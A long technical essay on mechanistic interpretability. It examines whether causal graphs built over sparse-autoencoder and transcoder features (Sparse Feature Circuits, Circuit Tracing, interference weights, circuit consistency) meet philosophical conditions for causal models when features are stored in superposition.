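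The layer where the side effect first appears can help separate these explanations. Layers run in order, so if a probe for the passive voice already responds at the edited layer, science cannot have caused that response through later layers. The response must come from the geometry, the latent or the probe. In the SSAE results of Mueller and colleagues, the edits and the probes were both at the last layer, so the low selectivity, between 0.29 and 0.50 on average, can hardly come from causal links that the network computes between the concepts.

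If the side effect appears only in later layers, a causal link is more plausible, though later layers may also use the edited direction in more than one way. To test this, the researcher can change the input instead of the activation. If making a prompt more scientific, with everything else in it unchanged, also makes the passive more likely, the link is part of how the model normally works. In the RAVEL case, one could give the model a story in which Paris now belongs to Japan and ask which continent Paris is on.

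A researcher can check whether the dictionary is at fault by trying another dictionary or a direction learned from labels. On the sentences about Mary and John, this showed that the simple SAEs were the problem. When every method fails on the same pair of concepts, as with latitude and longitude, the dictionary is less likely to be the cause.

Edit size is the easiest explanation to check, and there is reason to suspect it in the steering experiments. Guo and colleagues found that edits at five times a latent's highest activation usually had effects far from those the gradient predicted, and Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at that multiple. The probes that measured the effects had also been shown to be accurate only on ordinary sentences, so they may be less reliable after such a large edit. But a smaller edit is more selective only if it reduces the side effects by a larger proportion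 than the intended effect.

An edit that seems selective may have changed concepts that nobody measured, especially when only four were measured. It may also seem selective because the task doesn't depend on what was changed, as when Miller and colleagues swapped the names in word problems whose answers didn't depend on them.

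## What a causal graph over dictionary features claims, and when it fails

Selectivity scores measure how editing a latent changes the network's behaviour, but not the steps in between. To show those steps, researchers draw a causal graph with latents as nodes and arrows for the influence of earlier latents on later ones. An arrow implies that changing one latent would change another while the other nodes keep their values. When features overlap, this claim depends heavily on what counts as a node's value and how the other nodes could keep theirs.

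### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built their graphs from SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M. They trained separate SAEs for the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the MLPs (blocks of neurons that process each token on its own), and the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. A node is one latent at one position in the text, and its value is the latent's activation there. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct has its own node, called an error node.

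To find the nodes that matter for a behaviour, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and choose a number m that measures the behaviour. Here m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node a is

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where x is the first prompt and a′ is the value that the node has on the second. Later nodes can respond to the change, while the other latents in the same dictionary and the reconstruction error keep their values. An exact calculation would need a separate run of the network for each node. Marks and colleagues instead multiply the difference a′ − a by the gradient of m, averaged over ten points between the two prompts' values, and keep the nodes with large estimated effects.

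An arrow from an earlier node u to a later node d measures how much of u's effect on m goes directly to d and from there to the output. The estimate is

(∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u′ − u)

When both nodes are in the residual stream, u can also affect d through attention and MLP nodes between them. Marks and colleagues subtract the product of the derivatives along each of these routes. The remainder is the influence u would have on d if the nodes between them stayed fixed, so the arrow approximates Woodward's test for a direct cause.

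One of their graphs has 86 nodes and describes how the model chooses a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Early latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and some of them promote the matching verb forms in general. On a second route, latents that detect clause boundaries help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

### Attribution graphs

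*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts from a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest versions have 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

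Swapping a network's MLPs for these predictions gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for the 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly with at most 80% confidence. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

A *local* replacement model is built to study a single prompt. At each layer, it adds back the transcoder's error on that prompt. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the factors that normalisation uses to rescale activations. On that prompt, its outputs then match the original model's exactly.

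With these parts frozen, the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinear step left. Before its threshold, the value of a target latent t is a sum over the nodes that feed into it:

h_t = Σₛ aₛ w_{s→t}

Here aₛ is the activation of a source latent, and w_{s→t} is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target by all routes that don't pass through another latent. The arrow's weight is their product, so a source with activation 2 and w = 0.3 has an arrow of weight 0.6. These arrows measure contributions to the next node, rather than effects on the output as in Marks and colleagues' graphs. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate next tokens. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

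In one example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed latents that promote "DAG".

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

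### Holding every other feature fixed

Suppose the nodes for one layer were readouts. To test whether feature i is a direct cause of something in a later layer, an experimenter would have to change its readout while holding all the others fixed. If the experimenter adds a vector δ to the activation, readout j stays the same only when

wⱼ·δ = 0

This has to be true for every feature except i. If the directions of those d − 1 features span the m-dimensional space, the only solution is δ = 0, so neither the activation nor readout i can change.

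If a dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, the directions left after removing any one will normally still span the space. In the pentagon, for example, any two neighbouring directions span the plane. No feature could then pass the test for a direct cause, so the graph would have no arrows leaving that layer, whatever the network does with its activations.

Calculating the arrows from a formula doesn't help. With the three directions at 120 degrees, the readouts always sum to zero, so an output equal to r₁ also equals −r₂ − r₃ and 2r₁ + r₂ + r₃. The coefficient on r₁ is therefore 1, 0 or 2, depending on which formula the researcher uses. As with the formulas for arterial plaque, no possible state of the system would distinguish these three.

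Holding only the active features fixed usually leaves room for small changes, but the test then applies to a different set of variables on each prompt. The objection is correct for a graph over all the readouts of a layer. That set of variables fails Woodward's condition, so the missing arrows give no evidence about whether the features have effects.

### Setting latents between the encoder and the decoder

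Both kinds of graph avoid this problem because their nodes are latent activations that write into the network. An encoder computes all the latents of a layer in parallel, and none of them takes another as an input, so an experimenter can overwrite one after the encoder has run, and before the decoder uses it, without changing the others in that layer. In Pearl's terms, do(aᵢ = c) replaces only the equation for aᵢ.

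An experimenter can set all d latents this way, to any combination of values. The replacement model therefore meets Woodward's condition by construction, however much the directions overlap. The condition holds even when different settings have the same effect on later layers. For example, if three latents have directions 120 degrees apart, clamping them all to 1 has the same effect as clamping them all to 0, because their contributions cancel.

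However, the original network has no quantity that is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The condition holds for the variables of the replacement model, and the graph describes the original network only to the extent that the replacement model and the network respond alike when someone sets several latents at once. For a local replacement model, agreement with the network on the original prompt is no evidence of this, because the added error terms guarantee that agreement.

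Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which the replacement model and the original network could respond differently to an intervention. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a path of seven steps in which one Copenhagen latent activates the next. They also show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. A cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen path into first-layer latents that write to all the later layers. If the original network really does pass Copenhagen along from layer to layer, suppressing it in the middle layers could break the chain. In the replacement model, the first-layer latents would still write directly to the last layers. The two systems match on the prompt but would behave differently with Copenhagen active in the early layers and suppressed in the middle ones.

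### How well the original network matches

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching off one latent at a time in the original models. They compared the change in each later latent with the influence that the graph assigned to the pair, counting all paths between them. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs order effects fairly well, but a rank correlation does not test whether the predicted sizes are right.

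In a second test, which also compared sizes, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original network and measured the results one layer later. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, a prediction with a cosine of 0.8 cannot have an error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all the error at that layer comes from predicting the wrong direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers, and the sizes became far less accurate than the directions. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. Larger dictionaries did worse on size and perhaps slightly worse on direction.

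The case studies grouped latents with similar roles and set each latent in a group to the negative of its value. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, and the tens digit stayed the same, which fits the graph's separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. But suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

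These case studies are less demanding tests than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the edits, so the tests could not reveal influences that the graph omits because it holds those patterns fixed too. An encoder never computes a negative latent activation, so reversing the sign tests a value outside the latent's normal range.

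More importantly for independent settability, the edits change one latent or a group of latents that play the same role. They don't test the effect of raising one latent while lowering another that overlaps with it. If the network responded linearly, the effects of single edits would predict the combined effect, and the nearly perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found for pairs of latents gives some reason for optimism. Researchers can run further tests on open models with the free Python package *circuit-tracer*, which can set transcoder features to arbitrary values.

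Marks and colleagues did set very many latents at once. To test whether a circuit C is enough to produce a behaviour, they replaced the value of every node outside it with that node's average. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole behaviour. Applying the test from layer 2 onwards, they found that circuits of fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance on average. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The 86-node graph for relative clauses, however, scored only 0.21.

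Probably no input puts all the latents outside a circuit at their averages at once, so the high scores show that the network can tolerate at least one kind of very unusual joint setting. But faithfulness depends on a single number at the output, so a circuit could score well even if some of its arrows were wrong, as long as the errors cancelled or did not affect the choice of verb.

Another experiment separates two properties that always went together in a classifier's training data. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They found the latents the classifier depended on, and a person picked out those unrelated to profession. Switching these off raised the accuracy for profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The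 share of predictions that matched the subject's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The latents separated the two kinds of information well enough to fix the classifier, although the language model itself had presumably seen many male nurses and female professors.

### Interference as arrows between layers

Suppose an experimenter raises one feature by 1, and a second feature's direction overlaps with the first's by 0.6. In a graph of latent activations, the second feature's node in the same layer does not change, because the encoder has already run. But the residual stream carries the edit to the next layer's encoder, where a latent that reads along the second feature's direction receives an extra 0.6. The graph therefore has an arrow from the first feature in one layer to the second feature in the next.

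This arrow is correct by Woodward's test, because an experimenter can raise the first latent, hold its neighbours fixed, and see the later latent change. But the arrow may exist only because the two features share dimensions, not because the network has learned to compute one from the other.

Such arrows are unavoidable in superposition. Ameisen and colleagues call the part of a connection that is the same on every input a virtual weight. For a source s and a target t, it is

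V_{st} = (sum of the source's decoder directions at the layers in between) · (encoder direction of the target)

Consider two successive layers with 65,536 latents each and 2,304 dimensions between them. The roughly 4.3 billion virtual weights between the latents cannot all be chosen freely, because they all come from about 300 million numbers in the decoder and encoder directions. Suppose the right mechanism is for each latent to pass its value to its counterpart in the next layer, with a weight of 1 and no other connections. By the argument behind the Welch bound, the squares of each latent's unwanted weights add up to at least d/m − 1 = 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27.4 on average.

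When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes naming a game, many of the connected latents were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Some virtual weights connect latents that are never active together on real inputs, so these weights never affect the model's normal behaviour.

### Separating interference weights from meaningful ones

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, study such connections in networks where the right answer is known. They return to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, whose output for a list of features x is

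ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

We can also view this network as a simple circuit that should pass each feature on unchanged. The matrix U = WᵀW then contains the weights from each feature to itself and to every other feature. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the rest, so any nonzero entries off the diagonal are interference.

In Olah and colleagues' first experiment, 100 features share 20 dimensions and each is present on 2% of inputs. If all the directions had length one, the root-mean-square interference weight would be at least 0.2, by the Welch bound. They trained the network twice from different random starting points and compared the weights. The meaningful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in a small language model. When Olah and colleagues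 trained the toy networks for longer, the meaningful weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights also became more structured.

In this example a researcher could ignore small weights. To show why that fails in general, Olah and colleagues built a harder case in which the network has to imitate ReLU(Ax + v). Here A contains meaningful connections of many strengths between 128 features. With only 16 dimensions, weak meaningful weights and strong interference weights overlapped in size.

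Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of an interference weight. In the first, the network is expanded so that every feature has its own dimension, and all the weights between features are then trained freely. The interference in a weight is the difference between its actual value and the ideal value this training would produce. The second definition removes one weight at a time and measures how much the network's loss increases. A weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Both definitions require far too much compute for large models, because 30 million latents form about 450 trillion pairs, and each pair would need its own test.

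Olah and colleagues therefore tried criteria that need less computation on the toy network, counting a weight as meaningful if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The candidates were the size of the weight, its average effect on the target, the same average with more importance given to inputs where the target is strongly active, and how often the weight has any effect. These criteria did not work very well when judged by how many of the meaningful weights they found. They looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss the selected weights accounted for, since missing a few unimportant weights then makes little difference. Olah and colleagues stress that all their results are preliminary.

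Ameisen and colleagues had already used the target-weighted criterion on a language model. For a source i and a target j, it multiplies the virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

(E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

With this correction, many more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense. But some extremely small virtual weights scored high only because the latents often occur together, so the ranking depends heavily on co-occurrence.

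The correction also gives a score of zero to any pair of latents that are never active together, whatever their virtual weight. A pair may never be active together because the first latent reliably switches the second off. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for well-known people suppress latents for being unable to answer. This suppression helps determine whether the model invents an answer, but a score based on co-occurrence would tend to miss it.

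Interference may be worst between features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features, where each input contained two features from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values. Such a weight never affects the training loss, so nothing in the training data supports counting it as meaningful under either definition.

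An experimenter who sets features from both sets at once would still see its effect. Olah and colleagues accept that interference weights are real connections and mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They tentatively suggest that alignment researchers could ignore these weights and study the meaningful ones, but are not fully convinced that this is safe.

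The toy models also show a different problem, with the graph's arrows rather than its values. If a network has to double each of two features and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight of 2 can double both. Editing that weight to change how the network treats one feature then also changes how it treats the other. This is a failure of modularity, and it can occur whether or not the features' values are independently settable.

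### One prompt or every input

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. It predicts how much a small change to a source node will change a target node if the other nodes stay close to their values on that prompt. Testing this prediction only requires setting nodes to values near their original ones, which is usually possible even in superposition. A graph that predicts these small changes correctly can still be wrong about larger edits that switch on other latents.

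A graph offered as the general mechanism for a behaviour has to make predictions for every combination of values its nodes can take. Suppose latents A and C each add 0.3 to latent B, which switches on at 0.5, and no input activates A and C together. B stays off on every prompt, so no attribution graph shows it, and a researcher would reasonably dismiss both weights as interference. The general graph without those weights is accurate for every input, but it fails to predict that B receives 0.6 and switches on if an experimenter sets both A and C to 1.

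Averaging the graphs for many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the average still covers only combinations that occurred. Researchers can either keep the interference weights, which makes the graph almost impossible to read, or remove them and limit the graph to the kinds of input they studied. Removing them is reasonable, but Woodward's condition is meant to let a graph describe what would happen under every joint setting, and the limited graph no longer does. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model this way.

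General graphs are easier to justify when researchers can check every relevant input. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them. When they kept only latents that were active on at least ten of these sums, most of the virtual weights were interpretable without correction for co-occurrence. Latents for the individual numbers fed latents for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and these fed latents for sums ending in 5.

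The intermediate latents are there because a latent adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. A latent for "the sum is 5" that responded directly to the two numbers would have to be on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two cases add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the latent would also be on for at least one of those pairs, and both have the wrong sum. Data for every combination showed Ameisen and colleagues how the network avoids this error and let them correct their labels. They had labeled one latent as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represents "6 plus 9".

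### Whether the same latents recur

If a general graph describes how a model performs a task, many of the graph's nodes should be active in each example of the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call this property consistency. They also test specificity, which requires that removing a task's circuit harm that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

They used six tasks, including two-digit addition, logical expressions, multiple-choice science questions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its lists. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's list that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the accuracy lost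 by removing the task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits.

Across five models with up to 4 billion parameters, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of circuits made of individual neurons. Li and Subramani then repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents. The table compares the three kinds of circuit in that model and gives the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

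| Unit | Number in the model | Average size of a task's circuit | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 234 | at most about 24 | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The latent circuits were a tenth the size of the neuron circuits and about equally specific, but on average they contained only about a sixth of the latents that mattered for a given example. Most of their advantage in consistency over neurons came from addition, where consistency was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. For logical expressions and the science questions, consistency was between 2% and 5%. SAEs with four times as many latents gave similar results on the three tasks with the highest consistency.

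The latents can be important even when consistency is low. Removing the circuit for addition eliminated the model's ability to add, and removing the circuit for each of the three multiple-choice tasks eliminated 55% to 72% of the model's accuracy on that task. But the effects were far from confined to one task, since removing another task's circuit also reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31% on average.

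The sentences with two names show how a shared circuit can miss the mechanism. Removing the 256 latents that appeared in at least half of the examples left the accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead removed the latents that mattered most in each example, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. We would expect this if each name has its own latents. A graph could describe the general mechanism with one node for "the name that appears once", whose value is Mary in one sentence and Alice in another, but no individual latent is that variable.

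Ameisen and colleagues found the same kind of fragmentation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model continues with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Latents in larger transcoders were more specialised. This fragmentation is one reason they group related latents by hand. Grouping makes the graphs easier to compare across prompts, but the researcher then has to decide what setting the group to a value means, since many combinations of its members could count.

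The method for choosing nodes also matters. Li and Subramani estimated effects in two ways and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, the average overlap between the two methods on the *same* task was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for *different* tasks. For latents in Gemma, both methods did give the same main pattern of low consistency and high specificity. Marks and colleagues averaged effects over sentences with the same structure before choosing nodes, and found that their circuits for two related kinds of sentence shared more than 85% of their latents. A stable graph over latents therefore seems possible when the inputs are similar enough, though a latent can have a large average effect without being important in most individual sentences.

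## Causal models that allow for constrained values

If a layer has more features than dimensions, its readouts fail Woodward's condition of independent fixability. Some philosophers think this condition is too strict, and others have developed causal models whose variables constrain one another. Researchers can also limit the interventions that a model covers, choose different variables, or give up on a causal graph over the readouts.

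The three features at 120 degrees, whose readouts always add up to zero, offer a simple test of each approach.

### Disputes about the condition

Role functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. In a simple version, pain is the state that injury causes and that causes avoidance behaviour. Under this definition, pain without avoidance behaviour is impossible, so no pair of interventions could produce pain and prevent avoidance behaviour. The two variables therefore fail independent fixability. If a cause and its effect must be independently fixable, pain cannot cause avoidance behaviour, which contradicts the definition.

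Saying that pain causes avoidance only with some probability p doesn't help, because pain then can't occur when the probability of avoidance differs from p. The nerve activity that realises pain in humans doesn't have this problem, because it would still occur if a surgeon cut the pathways that lead from it to avoidance. Philosophers who accept the argument have to give up either functionalism or the condition, but the argument doesn't show which.

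Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they name latents after their effects. They identify "the latent that promotes *are*" by its direction, so they can clamp it and block its effect by overwriting later layers. This would be impossible if the name were a definition. The three readouts can also be identified by direction alone, and the relation between them is arithmetic, so the argument about pain gives no reason to exempt them from the condition.

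The case of position and velocity is closer to superposition. *Intervening on time derivatives* (Friend, 2021) considers a car driving towards a speed gun, whose reading depends on the car's velocity but not its position. At any given moment the car could have any velocity at any position, and Woodward counts position and momentum as independently fixable for much the same reason. But pressing the accelerator changes the velocity and, soon afterwards, the position. To change the velocity and still have the car at the same place when the gun takes its reading, the driver has to start further back by exactly the right distance. The two interventions then depend on each other, whereas Woodward's usual definition requires an intervention to be independent of the effect's other causes.

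Some philosophers, including Brad Weslake and Eric Yang, would keep position and velocity out of the same model. Friend objects that this gives the wrong answer. In a model without velocity, pressing the accelerator counts as an intervention on position, and because the reading changes, position appears to cause the reading.

In his reply, Woodward allows such variables to share a model. An experimenter testing whether X causes Y must hold the other variables fixed, except those related to X or Y by definition or in some similar non-causal way. Woodward developed this approach for properties that depend on underlying physical states, and argues that these properties can be causes in their own right. Friend applies the same exception to position and velocity, and finds that position again counts as a cause of the speed gun's reading.

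With the three features, the exception produces arrows from every readout to the output. Suppose the output equals r₁. Adding one unit of w₂ to the activation raises r₂ by 1 and lowers r₁ by ½, so the output falls by ½ and r₂ counts as a cause. This is less clearly a mistake than in the speed gun case, because the output also equals −r₂ − r₃. Still, the test can no longer distinguish the feature a researcher meant to study from the ones that moved with it.

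Friend's solution is to let interventions depend on each other, provided that the tested variable is the only one of their targets that changes. For example, suppose a juror's anxiety depends on their own vote and the verdict, and six of ten jurors, including this one, vote to acquit. To test how the juror's vote affects their anxiety when the verdict stays the same, an experimenter has to switch that vote to convict and another juror's vote to acquit.

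Compensated edits, which hold the other readouts constant, work in the same way. Friend therefore proposes a weaker condition, *respective fixability*, under which every combination of values must be possible but the interventions may depend on each other. Any set of readouts with linearly independent directions meets this condition. The three features at 120 degrees do not, because no coordinated intervention can give them readouts of 1, 1 and 1. The weaker condition clearly allows compensated edits, but it doesn't allow more features than dimensions.

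### Adding the constraints to the model

In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) keep all the variables and write the constraints into the model. An ordinary causal model consists of variables and equations. Theirs also has a set of permitted states, and some variables may have no equation. In their version of the cholesterol case, diet determines LDL, HDL and a third kind, VLDL. Total cholesterol has no equation, but it equals the sum of the three in every permitted state.

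As in Pearl's account, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. The result is any permitted state in which the remaining equations hold. If an experimenter sets the three kinds of cholesterol, their sum determines the total. If they also set the total to a different number, no permitted state remains. Beckers and colleagues then treat every statement about the result as vacuously true, so the model implies both that plaque would increase and that it would decrease. A researcher therefore has to check that a permitted state exists before relying on a prediction.

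Setting only the total to a new value also has no solution, because the equations for the three kinds still give the old sum. So Beckers and colleagues add an operation that *disconnects* a variable. It removes the variable's equation without choosing a value, so the constraints can determine one. If the experimenter raises the total by 20 and disconnects LDL, LDL rises by 20 and the other two stay the same. If they disconnect all three, many solutions remain, and the intervention is ambiguous in the sense of Spirtes and Scheines.

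The same notation describes edits to the three features. Suppose some output equals r₁ − 2r₂ (the coefficients are invented), all the readouts start at zero, and an experimenter sets r₁ to 1.

| Disconnected readouts | r₂ | r₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no solution | no solution | none |
| r₂ only | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| r₃ only | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| r₂ and r₃ | any two values that add up to −1 | | depends on r₂ |

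The plain edit, which adds one unit of w₁, is one of the many solutions in the last row. It changes r₂ and r₃ to −½, and the output is 2. "Set feature 1 to 1" could describe any of these edits, but researchers who use the notation must specify which other readouts may change.

In a large dictionary, this is a lot to specify. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a researcher who sets one of 65,536 readouts can hold at most 2,303 others fixed if their directions are linearly independent. The researcher must allow at least 63,232 others to change.

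Adding constraints also doesn't restore the usual test for a direct cause. The model still has no solution when r₁ changes while r₂ and r₃ are held fixed, and the arrows into the output still depend on which of several equivalent formulas the researcher uses.

Constraints are more useful for latent activations. Beckers and colleagues allow any set of permitted states, including sets defined by inequalities. If three latents read along the directions at 120 degrees with thresholds of zero, a state is permitted exactly when at least one latent is off, so the set still fails Woodward's condition. But an experimenter can hold two of the latents at zero and raise the third from 0 to 1. This is enough to test for an arrow, because Woodward's definition of a direct cause only requires holding the other variables fixed at *some* values.

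The arrow would still need careful interpretation. Latent activations of 1, 0 and 0 are compatible with many activation vectors, because r₂ and r₃ can be any two numbers at or below zero that add up to −1. If later layers respond to the differences between these vectors, setting the latents doesn't determine the output, and the researcher also has to report the vector.

### Limiting the interventions a model covers

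*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) includes the set of allowed interventions in the model. In one example, a room has two light bulbs, and the experimenter can't reach the switch but can remove either bulb. The model therefore covers four interventions: doing nothing, removing one bulb, removing the other, and removing both. It doesn't describe the effect of switching a bulb on. A model of the three readouts could likewise cover all joint settings that sum to zero and no others.

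Rubenstein and colleagues use such lists to compare a detailed model with a simplified one. A function τ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simplified model, and a function ω matches each allowed intervention i with an intervention on the simplified model. The simplified model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every i on the list,

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simplified model

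A physicist could work out how heating a gas changes the motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature, or use a model of temperature directly. Both routes should give the same answer, or the same probability distribution if the models involve chance. Total cholesterol fails as a replacement for LDL and HDL because diets with the same effect on it can have opposite effects on the heart. Every intervention on the simplified model must also match at least one on the detailed model, and if one intervention extends another, its match must extend the other's match.

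This standard is very easy to meet when few interventions are allowed. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) consider two unrelated models in which the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and the starting conditions never vary. Each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. Similarly, if a feature graph is tested with only a few edits, many incorrect graphs could pass the same tests.

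Beckers and Halpern therefore define a stricter relation, *strong abstraction*, which requires every intervention on the simplified model's variables to correspond to an intervention on the detailed model. This excludes much the same sets of variables as Woodward's condition does. In one example, the detailed model contains the 10,000 pixels of a square grid, each black or white. The simplified model contains the count of black pixels in the upper half and the count in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. An experimenter can set both counts to compatible values, but can't set one and leave the other free to take any value. The simplified model is therefore an abstraction over these joint settings, but not a strong abstraction.

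The same is true of the readouts at 120 degrees if the detailed model consists of the activation's two entries. A researcher can use them in a model that covers only joint settings, but can't use that model to determine the effect of setting one readout on its own.

An abstraction can meet Beckers and Halpern's formal definition without preserving "interventional validity", which is roughly the property of making correct predictions about interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example and argues that one also needs a rule for interpreting actions as interventions. In a neural network, the action is usually to add a vector, and the rule has to specify which features this counts as setting.

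In interpretability research, a sensible list of allowed interventions might include only edits that copy feature values from other real inputs, as in RAVEL. A causal graph restricted to these interventions can be accurate and useful, but it no longer covers unusual combinations, including those that might reveal interference or a hidden pathway. Researchers should also choose the list before they run the tests, because if they remove an intervention whenever the graph predicts its result wrongly, no experiment can count against the graph.

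### Invertible feature maps

Features are usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features, so overwriting a neuron doesn't isolate a feature. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) address this with an invertible map from activations to feature values. To set a feature, the experimenter applies the map, changes one value, and applies the inverse. The map can be a rotation, in which case the feature values are the activation's coordinates along perpendicular directions, but it can also be nonlinear.

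Geiger and colleagues define *modular features* as variables that such a map makes available and that behave like ordinary variables under intervention. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice must leave only the second value. The digits of a whole number meet both requirements. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397 and leaves the other digits alone, and the tens and units can be changed in either order with the same result.

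Plain edits to the three features fail the requirement about order. From an activation of zero, adding w₁ sets r₁ to 1 and gives readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting r₂ to 1 then takes 1.5 units of w₂ and changes the readouts to 0.25, 1 and −1.25. In the opposite order, the final readouts are 1, 0.25 and −1.25. Compensated edits to r₁ and r₂ would give 1, 1 and −2 in either order, but only by letting r₃ change.

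Geiger and colleagues include sparse autoencoders among the methods their theory covers, but a dictionary with more directions than dimensions doesn't directly fit their definition of modular features. The map from activations to readouts produces only triples whose entries add up to zero. If an experimenter changes one entry, the sum is no longer zero, so no activation corresponds to the new triple. The map from coefficients to activations is defined for every triple, but it has no inverse because it sends both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to the zero vector.

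A nonlinear map can't solve this if the features can take any real values. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that no continuous one-to-one map exists between lists of m real numbers and lists of d real numbers when d is greater than m. Discontinuous one-to-one maps do exist, but with them an arbitrarily small change in the activation could completely change the feature values.

Binary features can sometimes be set independently even when they share a dimension. For example, if one feature adds 1 to the dimension when it is on and the other adds 2, the possible sums are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Written in binary, each sum has one digit per feature, and an experimenter can set each digit separately. Geiger and colleagues regard the usefulness of any such decomposition as an empirical hypothesis. Here, the hypothesis is that later layers respond to the two digits separately, which requires a nonlinear readout.

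The latents in a replacement model also behave like ordinary variables under intervention, but the map from latents to the original network's activation is not invertible when there are more latents than dimensions. The latents' modularity is therefore a property of the replacement model and may not hold in the original network.

### Keeping only independent directions

A simpler solution is to remove variables until the rest are independent. For the three features, this means keeping two readouts and treating the third as a weighted sum of them. The remaining pair meets Woodward's condition, and experiments could confirm every arrow.

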